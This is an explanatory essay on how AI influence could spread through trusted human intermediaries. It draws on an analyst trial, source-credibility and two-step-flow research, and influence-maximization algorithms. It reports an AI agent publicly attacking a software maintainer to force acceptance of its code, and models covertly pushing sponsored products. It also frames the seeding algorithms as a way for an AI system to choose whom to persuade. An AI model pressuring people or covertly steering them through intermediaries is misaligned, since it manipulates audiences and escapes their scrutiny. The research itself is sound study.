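# Why capable AI systems might route persuasion through trusted human intermediaries

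## What it means for AI influence to pass through a person

An AI system can change the opinions of people who never use it. This happens when someone consults the system, comes away with a different view, a draft or a plan, and shares it with people who trust them. Researchers have run many experiments on how much AI systems change the views of their users, but they know much less about the effect on the people those users then talk to.

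Suppose a farming cooperative subsidizes an advisory service for its members and must either extend it to every farm or close it. An analyst studies the question for the board using an AI agent, a program that writes and runs code on request and comments on the results. At several points, two methods are reasonable, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and the agent argues for one. The analyst mostly follows its advice, writes a report and briefs the board. The directors question the analyst but never see the agent.

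The cooperative is fictional, but real analysts worked on its data. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave the task to 50 professionals in a randomized trial in which a coin flip set the agent's preference. The professionals sided with the agent on choices of method 86% of the time, and only 15% of them mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news account of the trial, the cooperative's board, also fictional, required the service to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%. No actual director read the reports, so the trial tested the agent's influence on the professionals but not whether that influence would carry through to a board.

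A board that accepts such a report assumes that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the AI company's own summary of the trial, calls this the usual assumption. If it is wrong, the directors can infer less from the analyst's signature than they think.

### The chain and its terms

AI influence passes through a person when an AI system influences someone, the intermediary, who then speaks, writes or decides in front of others. Those others are the audience, and they have had no contact with the AI system on the matter. Communication researchers have studied the step from intermediary to audience since the 1940s under the name two-step flow, the hypothesis that media influence reaches most people through acquaintances whose views they follow.

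The words "on the matter" are needed because few audiences today are entirely free of AI. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards use AI to summarize papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. A director who pastes the analyst's report into a chatbot is no longer part of the audience in the strict sense, because AI influence now reaches that director through both the analyst and the chatbot. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the analyst's agent, the director may mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

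The direct effect is the change an AI system causes in the person who interacts with it. The relayed effect is the change that interaction causes in the intermediary's audience. The main difficulty is establishing causation. An analyst who briefs a board after working with an AI agent would probably have persuaded the directors of something without it. The relayed effect is therefore the difference between the directors' views after this briefing and what their views would have been if the same analyst had briefed them without using the agent. Comparing their views before and after the meeting would also credit the AI system with the analyst's own influence.

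Either effect can be large while the other is small. The analyst may change sides and then address a board that had already made up its mind. Or an employee may forward an AI-drafted memo after barely reading it, and the memo may change the recipients' opinions but not the employee's.

Attribution concerns whether the intermediary, or the audience, knows and says that an idea came from an AI system. It can fail even when no one lies. More than half of the analysts in the trial rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. A director who asks "did you use AI for this?" may get a truthful yes without learning which choices the agent settled.

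### What travels: a belief, a text or a decision

Sometimes the AI has changed the intermediary's mind. A person who holds a belief can put it in their own words, defend it against questions and bring it up months later, but they may also garble it or never mention it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives some evidence of how changed beliefs affect what people say. In its experiments, participants wrote social media posts before and after a conversation with a model, and rated how likely they were to share them. After conversations in which the model argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of participants ready to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share ready to post against it rose by 22.2. These figures describe what participants said they would post, not how readers would have responded.

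People can pass on AI-written text that does not match their beliefs. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to write paragraphs on political questions and then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. In the main study, the writers changed the AI version only 23% of the time. Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers to be more confident and more extreme in their opinions when AI had helped. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that gave readers a different impression of them than their own words had.

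A decision is harder for an audience to spot, since it may come with no argument. If the analyst chooses to report yield per hectare, the board sees only that figure, and nothing prompts a director to ask how the service would look per dollar spent. Similarly, if a recruiter lets an AI system narrow the applications down to five, the hiring panel can debate those five candidates carefully but won't consider anyone the system left out.

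A person can also reject an AI's recommendation while passing on most of its text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's computers for attacks. The assistant investigated alerts and drafted reports, and human analysts filed the final version. Analysts who struck out the assistant's recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of its draft, compared with 97.2% for analysts who kept the recommendation. Later readers of these reports therefore got a human's judgment together with the AI's account of the evidence. An auditor who counted only rejected recommendations would have classed these cases as human independence, even though the analysts had typically kept most of the AI's draft.

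### Who chose the route

The chain looks much the same to the audience whether or not somebody designed it. But the distinction matters a great deal for judging the risk, and the evidence for the two cases also differs greatly.

An AI system might itself choose to persuade through an intermediary. To achieve some aim, it would identify a person whose opinion matters to the decision-makers and try to convince that person. There is little public evidence of this, though one real incident comes close. In a survey of failures by AI agents, Anthropic (2026) describes what an autonomous agent did after a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected its code. The agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. It tried to get its way through other people, but it used public pressure rather than winning over someone the maintainer trusted.

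A human actor, such as a seller, a campaign or a government, may choose the route instead. Many experiments have studied this kind of influence, but they tend to measure only its effect on the user. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested five leading models on 2,012 participants in a realistic shopping task. Some of the models were covertly instructed to push sponsored products, and they did so effectively. Few shoppers noticed, and the shoppers stood behind their choices as firmly as people whom no model had tried to persuade. The experiment covered only the shoppers' own choices, so whether any of them went on to recommend the product to a friend is unknown.

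An AI system's success with its users is a poor guide to how far its influence spreads beyond them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review backed by more than 30 governments and international bodies, notes that AI companies have investigated influence operations run with their products and found little sign that people widely shared the content. The report also cites an estimate that complaints consumers wrote with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote themselves. In that case, the consumer both plans the persuasion and acts as the intermediary, and the company that pays the compensation is the audience.

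Often nobody chooses to route AI influence through a person. People ask for help with a report or a letter, and the system's writing habits show up in what other people read. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, no one told the models to make writers sound surer of themselves, yet models from three different companies shifted readers' impressions in largely the same direction.

The analyst trial is an odd case because, strictly speaking, the researchers planned the influence by giving the agent its preferences through hidden instructions. They did this to measure the effect of ordinary preferences, which do exist. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), KIberblick's German account of the trial, describes a comparison in which an agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The researchers warn, as 凤凰网 reports, that many teams using one model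 could produce a false consensus. A board that commissions three analysts as a precaution might then get the same opinion from all of them.

Most of the evidence on the chain concerns this unplanned kind of influence, partly for practical reasons. A researcher can randomize ordinary writing help and then show the results to readers, but an AI system secretly cultivating a minister's adviser is hard to stage and even harder to detect. This imbalance should limit what anyone concludes. The fact that analysts follow an agent's preferences is good evidence that AI influence can pass through a person, but it is no evidence that an AI system has deliberately sought to use people this way.

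### Persuasion, manipulation and the helpful case

Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest, rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They add that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two in practice.

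An intermediary makes the line even harder to draw, because each link must be judged separately. The agent in the analyst trial falsified nothing and was instructed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. But it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, as KIberblick notes, and the participants did not know it was arguing for one side. An analyst who then briefs a board in good faith manipulates nobody, but the directors still lack a fact they would probably want. Covert product placement is easier to judge and counts as manipulation at the first link. Unplanned influence fits the definition poorly because it serves no goal, although according to the same review, AI content may have manipulative effects no one intended.

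Much relayed influence is plainly good. For example, a doctor might have a patient who keeps stopping his blood pressure drug because he feels fine. She asks an AI system how to explain a condition that has no symptoms, gets a comparison clearer than her usual explanation, checks that it is accurate and uses it at the next appointment. The patient understands and takes the pills. Her view of the drug has not changed, and the effect on him comes entirely from the better explanation. Few people would say she had to tell him that an AI system helped her with it.

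AI may also have improved the quality of the work in the analyst trial. According to 凤凰网, 55% of the analyses people did without AI contained serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those they did with the agent. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work without AI, so part of the gap may reflect who was in each group. Still, a board could well receive a report that is more competent but less independent than one written without AI.

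### Two units of effect

Persuasion studies report results mainly in percentage points and standard deviations. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If 40 out of 100 shareholders support a plan before a briefing and 52 support it afterward, support has risen by 12 percentage points, which is a 30 percent increase.

Researchers also use "percentage points" for movement along a scale from 0 to 100, where an average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone warmed slightly to the plan and no one changed their vote. Bengio and colleagues list a drop of 16.5 percentage points in belief in conspiracy theories, which measures how strongly people agreed. The drop of 23.9 percentage points in willingness to post in favor of a conspiracy theory is a change in the share of people willing to post, so it is not necessarily the larger effect.

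A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it lets us compare studies that use different scales. In the work by Röttger and colleagues, AI help raised the writers' apparent confidence by 7.8 points out of 100. Readers' ratings of the human-written paragraphs had a standard deviation of 24.1, so the effect is about 0.32 standard deviations. If the ratings are bell-shaped, that would move a writer from the middle of the group to ahead of roughly 63% of it. Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less, with a standard deviation of 20.5, and dividing by that instead gives 0.38.

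Pass-through is the relayed effect divided by the direct effect on the intermediary, so it measures how much of the direct effect reaches the final audience. If the agent moves the analyst 20 points toward closing the advisory service, and the directors end up 5 points closer to closing it than they otherwise would have been, pass-through is 0.25. Both effects must be measured on the same scale, so the choice of unit matters more for a chain than for a single conversation.

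## Why the same message persuades more from a trusted source

Pass-through can be greater than 1. An argument that moved the analyst 20 points toward closing the advisory service might move the directors 25, because they hear it from a colleague they trust, while the analyst heard it from a program. The effect of changing the speaker depends on source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the audience thinks the speaker is. Psychologists study source credibility by giving people the same text attributed to different sources.

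### The Yale experiment

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an early and much-cited test of this kind, run on students in a history course at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four articles about the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the prospects for an atomic submarine, the blame for a steel shortage and the future of movie theaters in the age of television. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Students generally trusted two of the sources in every booklet and distrusted the other two. The submarine article, for instance, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had.

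The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterward and again four weeks later. Right after reading, the share of opinions that had moved toward the article's position, minus the share that had moved away, was 23.0% when the article was attributed to a trusted source and 6.6% when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so these percentages represent 28 and 8 net changes, each out of 122 readings.

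The gap between trusted and untrusted sources also varied by topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer's name produced a net opinion shift of 36%, while *Pravda*'s produced none. On movie theaters, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

Trust made almost no difference to what the students learned. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after reading a distrusted one. But trust did affect how they judged the same facts. Among students who had not already shared the article's view, 50% thought its conclusion was justified when they trusted the source, compared with 37% when they did not.

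Hovland and Weiss compared trusted sources with distrusted ones but did not include a neutral source. They suspected that most of the difference came from students rejecting the distrusted sources, and they said that only a neutral baseline could settle it. If they were right, having a trusted person deliver an AI's argument helps more by avoiding distrust of the AI than by adding trust in the person, and it achieves little with an audience that never distrusted the AI.

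### Expertise, trustworthiness and the size of the effect

The usual division of credibility into expertise and trustworthiness comes from *Communication and Persuasion*, a 1953 book by Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley. Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks, in *Scaling the Idea of Opinion Leadership to Address Health Misinformation*, stress that both qualities are perceived by the listener, who must believe that the speaker knows the truth and will tell it. A speaker may have only one of them, like a car dealer who knows engines but isn't trusted, or a loyal friend who is trusted but knows nothing about engines.

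The Yale pairs mixed expertise and honesty. *Pravda* presumably had access to people who understood reactors, but American students in 1951 doubted its honesty. The gossip columnist had no obvious reason to lie about movie theaters but might not know much about the business. An AI system could fall short in either way. A director may believe that a chatbot has read more farm economics than anyone on the staff and still suspect that the company behind it has slanted its answers. The same message can then be more persuasive coming from an analyst the director considers honest, even if the analyst knows less than the chatbot.

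*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and concluded that credible sources generally persuade more, though under certain conditions credibility is a liability. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), a meta-analysis, combined 54 data sets to estimate the size of the effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports its estimate of the immediate effect as 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average reader of a credible source is more persuaded than about 64 to 66% of the people who read the same message from a non-credible one.

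That figure reflects a strong contrast, because Kumkale and colleagues kept only studies in which the researchers had successfully made one source look credible and the other not. Everyday contrasts are weaker. In *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026) compared health experts with ordinary users on social media and found the experts only marginally more persuasive. In one experiment they reviewed, viewers found a TikTok speaker who identified as a clinical psychologist less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom. Simmonds and colleagues point out that patients and carers have knowledge from living with an illness, which others may reasonably value. So the endorsement that would help an argument most may come from someone without credentials.

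### Attention

According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model (1986), how much a speaker's reputation matters depends on how carefully people think the message through, which they call "elaboration." People who are able and motivated to do so judge a message mainly by its arguments, while people who are tired, busy or indifferent need an easier guide, such as the speaker's reputation. For example, a director who works through an analyst's appendix will be swayed by good calculations and put off by bad ones, whoever did them, but one who only skims the summary is more likely to accept it because the analyst is usually right.

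On this account, a trusted intermediary should help most with inattentive audiences. Kumkale and colleagues found this pattern only when people had no existing attitude to the subject and could not form one from the message itself. Even then, the advantage had faded when the researchers measured attitudes again, an average of about two weeks later. A trusted name therefore helps more in a single vote on an unfamiliar question than in a long public argument over abortion or gun control, where most people already have a view.

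### Arguing against interest

Listeners also ask whether a speaker is taking a position because it is true or because it suits the speaker to say it. The second explanation becomes much less plausible when speakers argue against their own apparent interest.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the directors think the advisory service is equally likely to be failing or working. A consultant who would win a contract if the service closed recommends closing it. The directors believe the consultant would do this 90% of the time if the service were failing and 60% of the time if it were working. The recommendation therefore multiplies the odds of failure by 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the directors' estimate of the probability of failure from 50% to 60%. Now suppose the same recommendation comes instead from an analyst whose own job depends on the service. The directors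 believe the analyst would recommend closure 50% of the time if the service were failing and 5% of the time if it were working. The odds of failure rise tenfold, and the directors' estimate rises from 50% to 91%.

The Yale experiment could not show this, because Hovland and Weiss chose sources who could plausibly have taken either side. They do describe earlier research in which American soldiers who thought an army film was propaganda changed their opinions less than those who thought it was meant to inform. But they note that suspicious people may be harder to persuade in general, so the result does not prove that the suspected motive made the difference.

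A person who passes on a message may not share the interest behind it. Suppose a chatbot steers a shopper to a sponsored product, and the shopper recommends it to a friend but earns nothing by doing so. The friend considers whether the shopper has a motive, correctly finds none, and has no reason to look for the seller's. This is perhaps the clearest way an honest intermediary could make a self-interested message more persuasive, though it only works if the audience would otherwise have suspected the AI system.

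### When people forget the source

Four weeks after the Yale students read their booklets, the trusted sources no longer had a persuasive advantage. Agreement with them had dropped by 10.7 percentage points, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4. The net shift in opinion since before the reading was now about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones.

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in persuasion from a distrusted source. The first explanation was that people forget who said something sooner than they forget what was said. But many of the students could still name the source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss proposed a weaker version in which people come to recall the argument without thinking of who made it, and their distrust of the source no longer leads them to reject it.

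The effect is fragile. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate." In their own long series of experiments, they mostly found it when people learned about the dubious source after reading the message, not before. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and confirmed that the order matters. They also found larger effects when the arguments and the reason for doubt were both strong initially, and when readers were able and willing to think about the message. The Yale experiment lacked a comparison with people who never saw the message, which a strict test requires.

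The sleeper effect weakens the case for using an intermediary when the aim is a lasting change of opinion, because an audience that discounts an AI's argument today may no longer do so in a month. It also suggests how an AI's argument might spread through someone who rejected it. An analyst could dismiss a chatbot's case against the advisory service in March, forget where it came from, and make the same case to the board in May. This is less likely with a chatbot, however, because users know the source before they read the argument. A sleeper effect is more likely with an article that discloses at the bottom that an AI wrote it.

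### Do people discount AI?

Based on this research, a human intermediary should add the most persuasive power when the audience distrusts the AI system, pays little attention to the argument and believes the speaker has nothing to gain. Of these conditions, researchers have tested distrust of AI most directly. To measure how much more persuasive a text becomes when it is attributed to a person, they have an AI write it, tell some people that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and compare how much each group's views change.

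Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether the stated author of a political message changes how much it persuades. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write one message in favor of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told 1,601 Americans that the author was an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or told them nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose 1.04 points more with the human label than with the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain, and messages labeled as AI-written were no less persuasive than unlabeled ones. The labels also didn't change how willing people were to share the message.

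The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, where the named source should matter most. Their data are compatible with a human advantage of up to 2.9 points, so they don't rule out a modest penalty for the AI label. Older participants did respond about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment dates from July 2024, when many people had less experience with these systems.

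*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello et al., 2025) tested conversations instead of single messages. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it over two rounds. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to an "expert." Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups.

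Calling the AI an "expert" disguised it only weakly. Afterward, only 45% of the people told this clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin cautioned in an interview (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*) that the finding applies to this setting and does not mean that sources never matter.

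A likely reason the label had little effect is that the arguments themselves persuaded participants. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) analyzed what AI systems said in conversations of this kind and how participants explained their own changes of mind. Larger drops in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. That fits the elaboration likelihood model, since someone who has just typed out a cherished theory and received a detailed reply is paying attention.

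### Where the discount appears, and where it reverses

The strongest evidence that people discount what an AI tells them comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had predicted the opposite, that people would be less defensive with a machine. They recruited people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dispute a COVID-related conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Relative to people who chatted about an unrelated topic, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a human.

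The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so medical expertise cannot explain the advantage, but trustworthiness might. Participants rated the "human" as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. But Ballot and colleagues asked about neutrality only after the conversation, so some people may have called the AI biased because it had just contradicted them. They also removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group in the "human" condition.

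A human name mattered here but not in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI and are warier still when the topic is health. The elaboration likelihood model would predict that the source matters less for health, because people pay closer attention to arguments about things that affect them. But a person who badly wants the right answer may treat the speaker's identity as further evidence, and someone who already suspects a cover-up of vaccine dangers has particular reason to ask who is speaking.

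Other experiments found that people respond better to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies with Jung in which participants debated questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed their opponent was either a chatbot or another participant, though a language model wrote every reply. People argued less with the supposed chatbot, and it persuaded them more. In pilot studies, participants had said that an AI's position was fixed or that it could not really hold an opinion. People who think they can't change an opponent's mind have little reason to argue, so they rehearse fewer of their own objections. An AI that worked through a human intermediary would lose this advantage, because the audience would argue more.

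Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found a related pattern with political arguments they had prepared themselves. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that people were more open to a case against their own position, and more willing to share it, when they thought an AI had made it. They regarded AI as well informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them, much as listeners regard a speaker with nothing to gain. An intermediary would be useful if people discounted arguments from AI, but these participants were more open to them, although being open to an argument is not the same as accepting it.

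A warning about political bias can reduce that credit. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that the model's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest warning, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced the change in belief by 28%. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, the share who fully reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Participants who saw this warning also wrote and argued more, which Tomaino and Jung found people usually don't do with a chatbot.

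So distrust of AI is neither constant nor universal. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about the political leanings of AI systems, but that could change if politicians keep attacking these systems. An intermediary would then become more valuable, as long as the audience did not connect the intermediary's argument with the AI. Even so, the AI kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect after a warning designed to destroy trust in it.

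### How much an intermediary's credibility is worth

The "human" in each of these trials was a stranger, with or without a job title, whereas the cooperative's directors may have relied on the same analyst for ten years. Such personal trust could give a human messenger a larger advantage than the label "policy expert" does, but the trials didn't measure its effect.

The gain from using a human source also has to outweigh what gets lost in retelling. In the trial by Ballot and colleagues, the human label raised the effect from 7.9 points to 13.8, so a person who conveyed the AI's case with 57% of its original force would do as well as the AI making it directly. The small difference in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, taken at face value, would require the person to preserve about 90%. A colleague summarizing a long exchange from memory could easily lose more than the remaining 10%.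 And if people argue less with a machine, as in the studies by Tomaino and Jung, even a word-perfect retelling would do worse than the original.

Credibility alone is therefore a weak general reason for an AI system, or whoever runs it, to work through people. It can be a good reason with a suspicious audience, such as vaccine skeptics or voters who have heard that the system favors the other party. With other audiences, the case for working through people depends more on access and standing. Unlike a chatbot that no director has opened, the analyst has a place at the board meeting and the authority to answer the directors' questions.

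## Which people pass opinions on to others

The cooperative's analyst can influence the directors because briefing them is part of the job. Most opinions spread less formally, among friends, relatives and coworkers, and some people's opinions spread much further than others'. Anyone who wants to send an AI's argument through people has to choose those people first, and a long line of research, most of it older than chatbots, shows that choosing them is hard.

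### The two-step flow

The research began in 1940, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the US presidential election. Their interviewers questioned 600 of the voters every month from May to November and returned to the others only once. They found that voters talked about the election with people they knew more often than they read or heard about it in the media, and that these conversations did more to change their votes.

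The interviewers looked for opinion leaders, people whose views others in their circle regularly seek or follow, by asking voters whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas and whether anyone had asked for their advice. Katz (2022) recalls in *His Master's Voice* that the researchers came to suspect that these everyday leaders knew the political coverage better than the people they influenced did. That suspicion led Lazarsfeld to the two-step flow hypothesis, in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to people who follow the coverage less closely.

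The Erie interviewers had to take the leaders' word for their influence, because they seldom met the people the leaders had advised. For Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* (1955), interviewers in Decatur, Illinois, asked women to name the people who had influenced their recent choices in household shopping, fashion, public affairs and films, then tried to find those people. According to *Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz on Opinion Leadership*, a later account, the study covered 718 women over the age of 16, and the researchers profiled the leaders by stage of life, social status and sociability.

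Each social group had its own leaders, since people talk mostly with others of similar age and standing. Women with large families did a lot of shopping and tended to lead on it, while young single women led on fashion and films. High status helped mainly in public affairs. A woman whom others consulted about groceries might well ask someone else about politics.

A list of "influential people" would have limited use because influence can be local and specific to a topic. Katz and Lazarsfeld used "opinion leaders" to mean people who influence those in their immediate surroundings, not officials, newspaper columnists or celebrities. A farmer whose neighbors ask him about seed may have no influence on their views of vaccines, so an AI system trying to change their views on both subjects might need two different intermediaries in the same village.

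### More than two steps

Katz reviewed the early studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and concluded that they largely supported the two-step hypothesis but refined it considerably. The main correction was that two steps are too few. Opinion leaders have advisers of their own, and their followers also read newspapers. Communication researchers call this pattern the multi-step flow. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) cites research on word-of-mouth recommendations in a fairly small population, where 90% of the chains ran for more than one step and 38% involved at least four people.

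Each time an opinion is passed on, its effect on each person weakens, but it can reach more people. Suppose an AI system moves one person by 20 points, each person who changes their mind talks to three others, and pass-through is 0.5, so each listener moves half as far as the person who spoke to them. The first three listeners move by 10 points each and the next nine by 5 points each. The total change at each step therefore grows from 20 points to 30 and then to 45. With only one listener per person, it would shrink to 10 and then 5. Real circles of friends overlap, so some of those nine people would have heard the argument already.

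The second correction separates hearing about something from being persuaded of it. As early as 1960, critics of the two-step flow warned against using it to describe how news first reaches people, because many people hear it directly from the media. Those people may still ask someone they know what to think of it. A director could learn from a newspaper that crop yields had fallen but still wait for the analyst's opinion on whether the advisory service was to blame.

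Opinions can also need more repetition than information does. One person can tell a whole village when the clinic opens, but persuading a mother to give up a remedy her family has always used may take several people, each of whom makes the change look more normal. In network research, a person's adoption threshold is the share of their contacts who must adopt something before they do. When that threshold is high, a single intermediary is much less useful, even if people respect them greatly.

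### Choosing whom to persuade

Someone with a complete map of who influences whom, who can persuade only a few people directly, must decide which people to persuade. Marketers face this problem when they decide who should get free samples. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) defined the problem precisely and gave a practical solution. The task is to choose a set A of k people that maximizes σ(A), the expected number of people who hold the new opinion at the end if the people in A hold it at the start.

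The best people to persuade first depend on how opinions spread. In one model used by Kempe and colleagues, the independent cascade, each newly persuaded person gets a single chance to persuade each contact and succeeds with a fixed probability. Finding the best set of k people is impractical in a large network, so Kempe and colleagues used a greedy algorithm. It starts with nobody and repeatedly adds the person who most increases the expected number of people persuaded, given those already chosen, until it has k people.

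Suppose that in a group of seven people, Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dev, Ben is also friends with Eli, and Faye and Gus know only each other. Each attempt at persuasion has a 50% chance of success. If an AI system persuades Ana, the expected number of people persuaded is 1 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. Ana counts as 1, each of her three friends as 0.5, and Eli as 0.25, because he changes his mind only if Ana persuades Ben and Ben persuades him.

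| Person | Friends | Expected total if chosen first | Expected gain if added after Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2.75 | – |
| Ben | 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Carla | 1 | 2.125 | 0.5 |
| Dev | 1 | 2.125 | 0.5 |
| Eli | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Faye | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gus | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With k = 2, the greedy algorithm picks Ana and then either Faye or Gus, for an expected total of 4.25, even though Faye looked like the worst choice in the first round. Picking the two people with the most friends, Ana and Ben, gives only 3.5, because Ana would have persuaded Ben half the time anyway.

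The greedy algorithm works well because returns diminish. Ben adds 2.5 people when nobody else has been chosen but only 0.75 after Ana. In general, σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T) whenever the set T contains everyone in S. At any stage, adding all k people from the best possible set would at least close the gap between the current spread and the best total. Because returns diminish, at least one of those people would close at least 1/k of the gap if added alone. The algorithm adds whoever increases the spread most, so it closes at least as much. After k rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The algorithm therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible spread, minus a small error from estimating σ by simulation.

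The algorithm can miss the best choice. If the seven people instead stood in a line and each knew only their neighbors, it would pick the person in the middle first and reach an expected total of about 4.13. Choosing the second and sixth people would give 4.56.

Kempe and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by co-authored papers. In one model, the physicists it chose spread an idea to about 18% more people than those with the most links did. Well-connected physicists often worked with each other, so persuading all of them added little. In another model, where each joint paper gave a 10% chance of persuasion, choosing more than 12 physicists at random spread the idea further than choosing the same number with the most links.

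The same method can give some people more weight than others. An AI system trying to close the advisory service could give a director's opinion as much weight as those of a hundred farmers, and the 63% guarantee would still hold. But the method needs a map of the network and a probability for every link. Kempe and colleagues had a map of coauthors and assumed the probabilities.

### Easily influenced people

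Watts and Dodds asked whether influential people matter as much as the two-step flow suggests. They simulated populations of 10,000 people with random links, started a new opinion with one person and counted how many others adopted it. They called the 10% of people with the most influence over others "influentials."

In Watts and Dodds's main model, people adopt an opinion once a certain fraction of their contacts have done so. With the 18% threshold they use for illustration, someone with five contacts adopts the opinion as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20%, but someone with six contacts needs two. The best-connected people are therefore the hardest to convince. An opinion spreads widely only if enough people who can be convinced by a single contact are linked to each other.

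Whether an opinion spread widely depended mostly on the network. If people had too few links, the opinion soon ran out of people to reach. If they had too many, a single adopter was too small a share of anyone's contacts to persuade them. Between these extremes, almost anyone could start a large cascade. When people influenced three others on average, the most influential people influenced about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average.

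Watts and Dodds then changed the assumptions to give influentials a better chance. In one version, the most influential person reached 119 others. When conditions barely allowed cascades, influentials in this version started ones more than ten times as large as average. But cascades in this unequal population were generally smaller than in the more equal one, because concentrating influence in a few people left easily persuaded people with less influence. In some populations divided into close-knit groups, influentials started smaller cascades than average people did.

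These are simulations, and Watts and Dodds stress that their models are neither realistic nor exhaustive. They doubt whether highly influential people cause large shifts in public opinion, though they don't deny that some people strongly influence those around them. A single respected analyst may be enough for an AI system that needs to convince eight directors, but winning over a few well-placed people may do little to change what a country thinks unless many others are ready to follow.

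The greedy algorithm also has a weakness under the threshold model. If everyone needs half their contacts to agree, the second persuaded friend may matter far more than the first, so returns no longer diminish. Kempe and colleagues showed that with a fixed threshold like this, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result anywhere near the best, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently.

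### Trials in real villages

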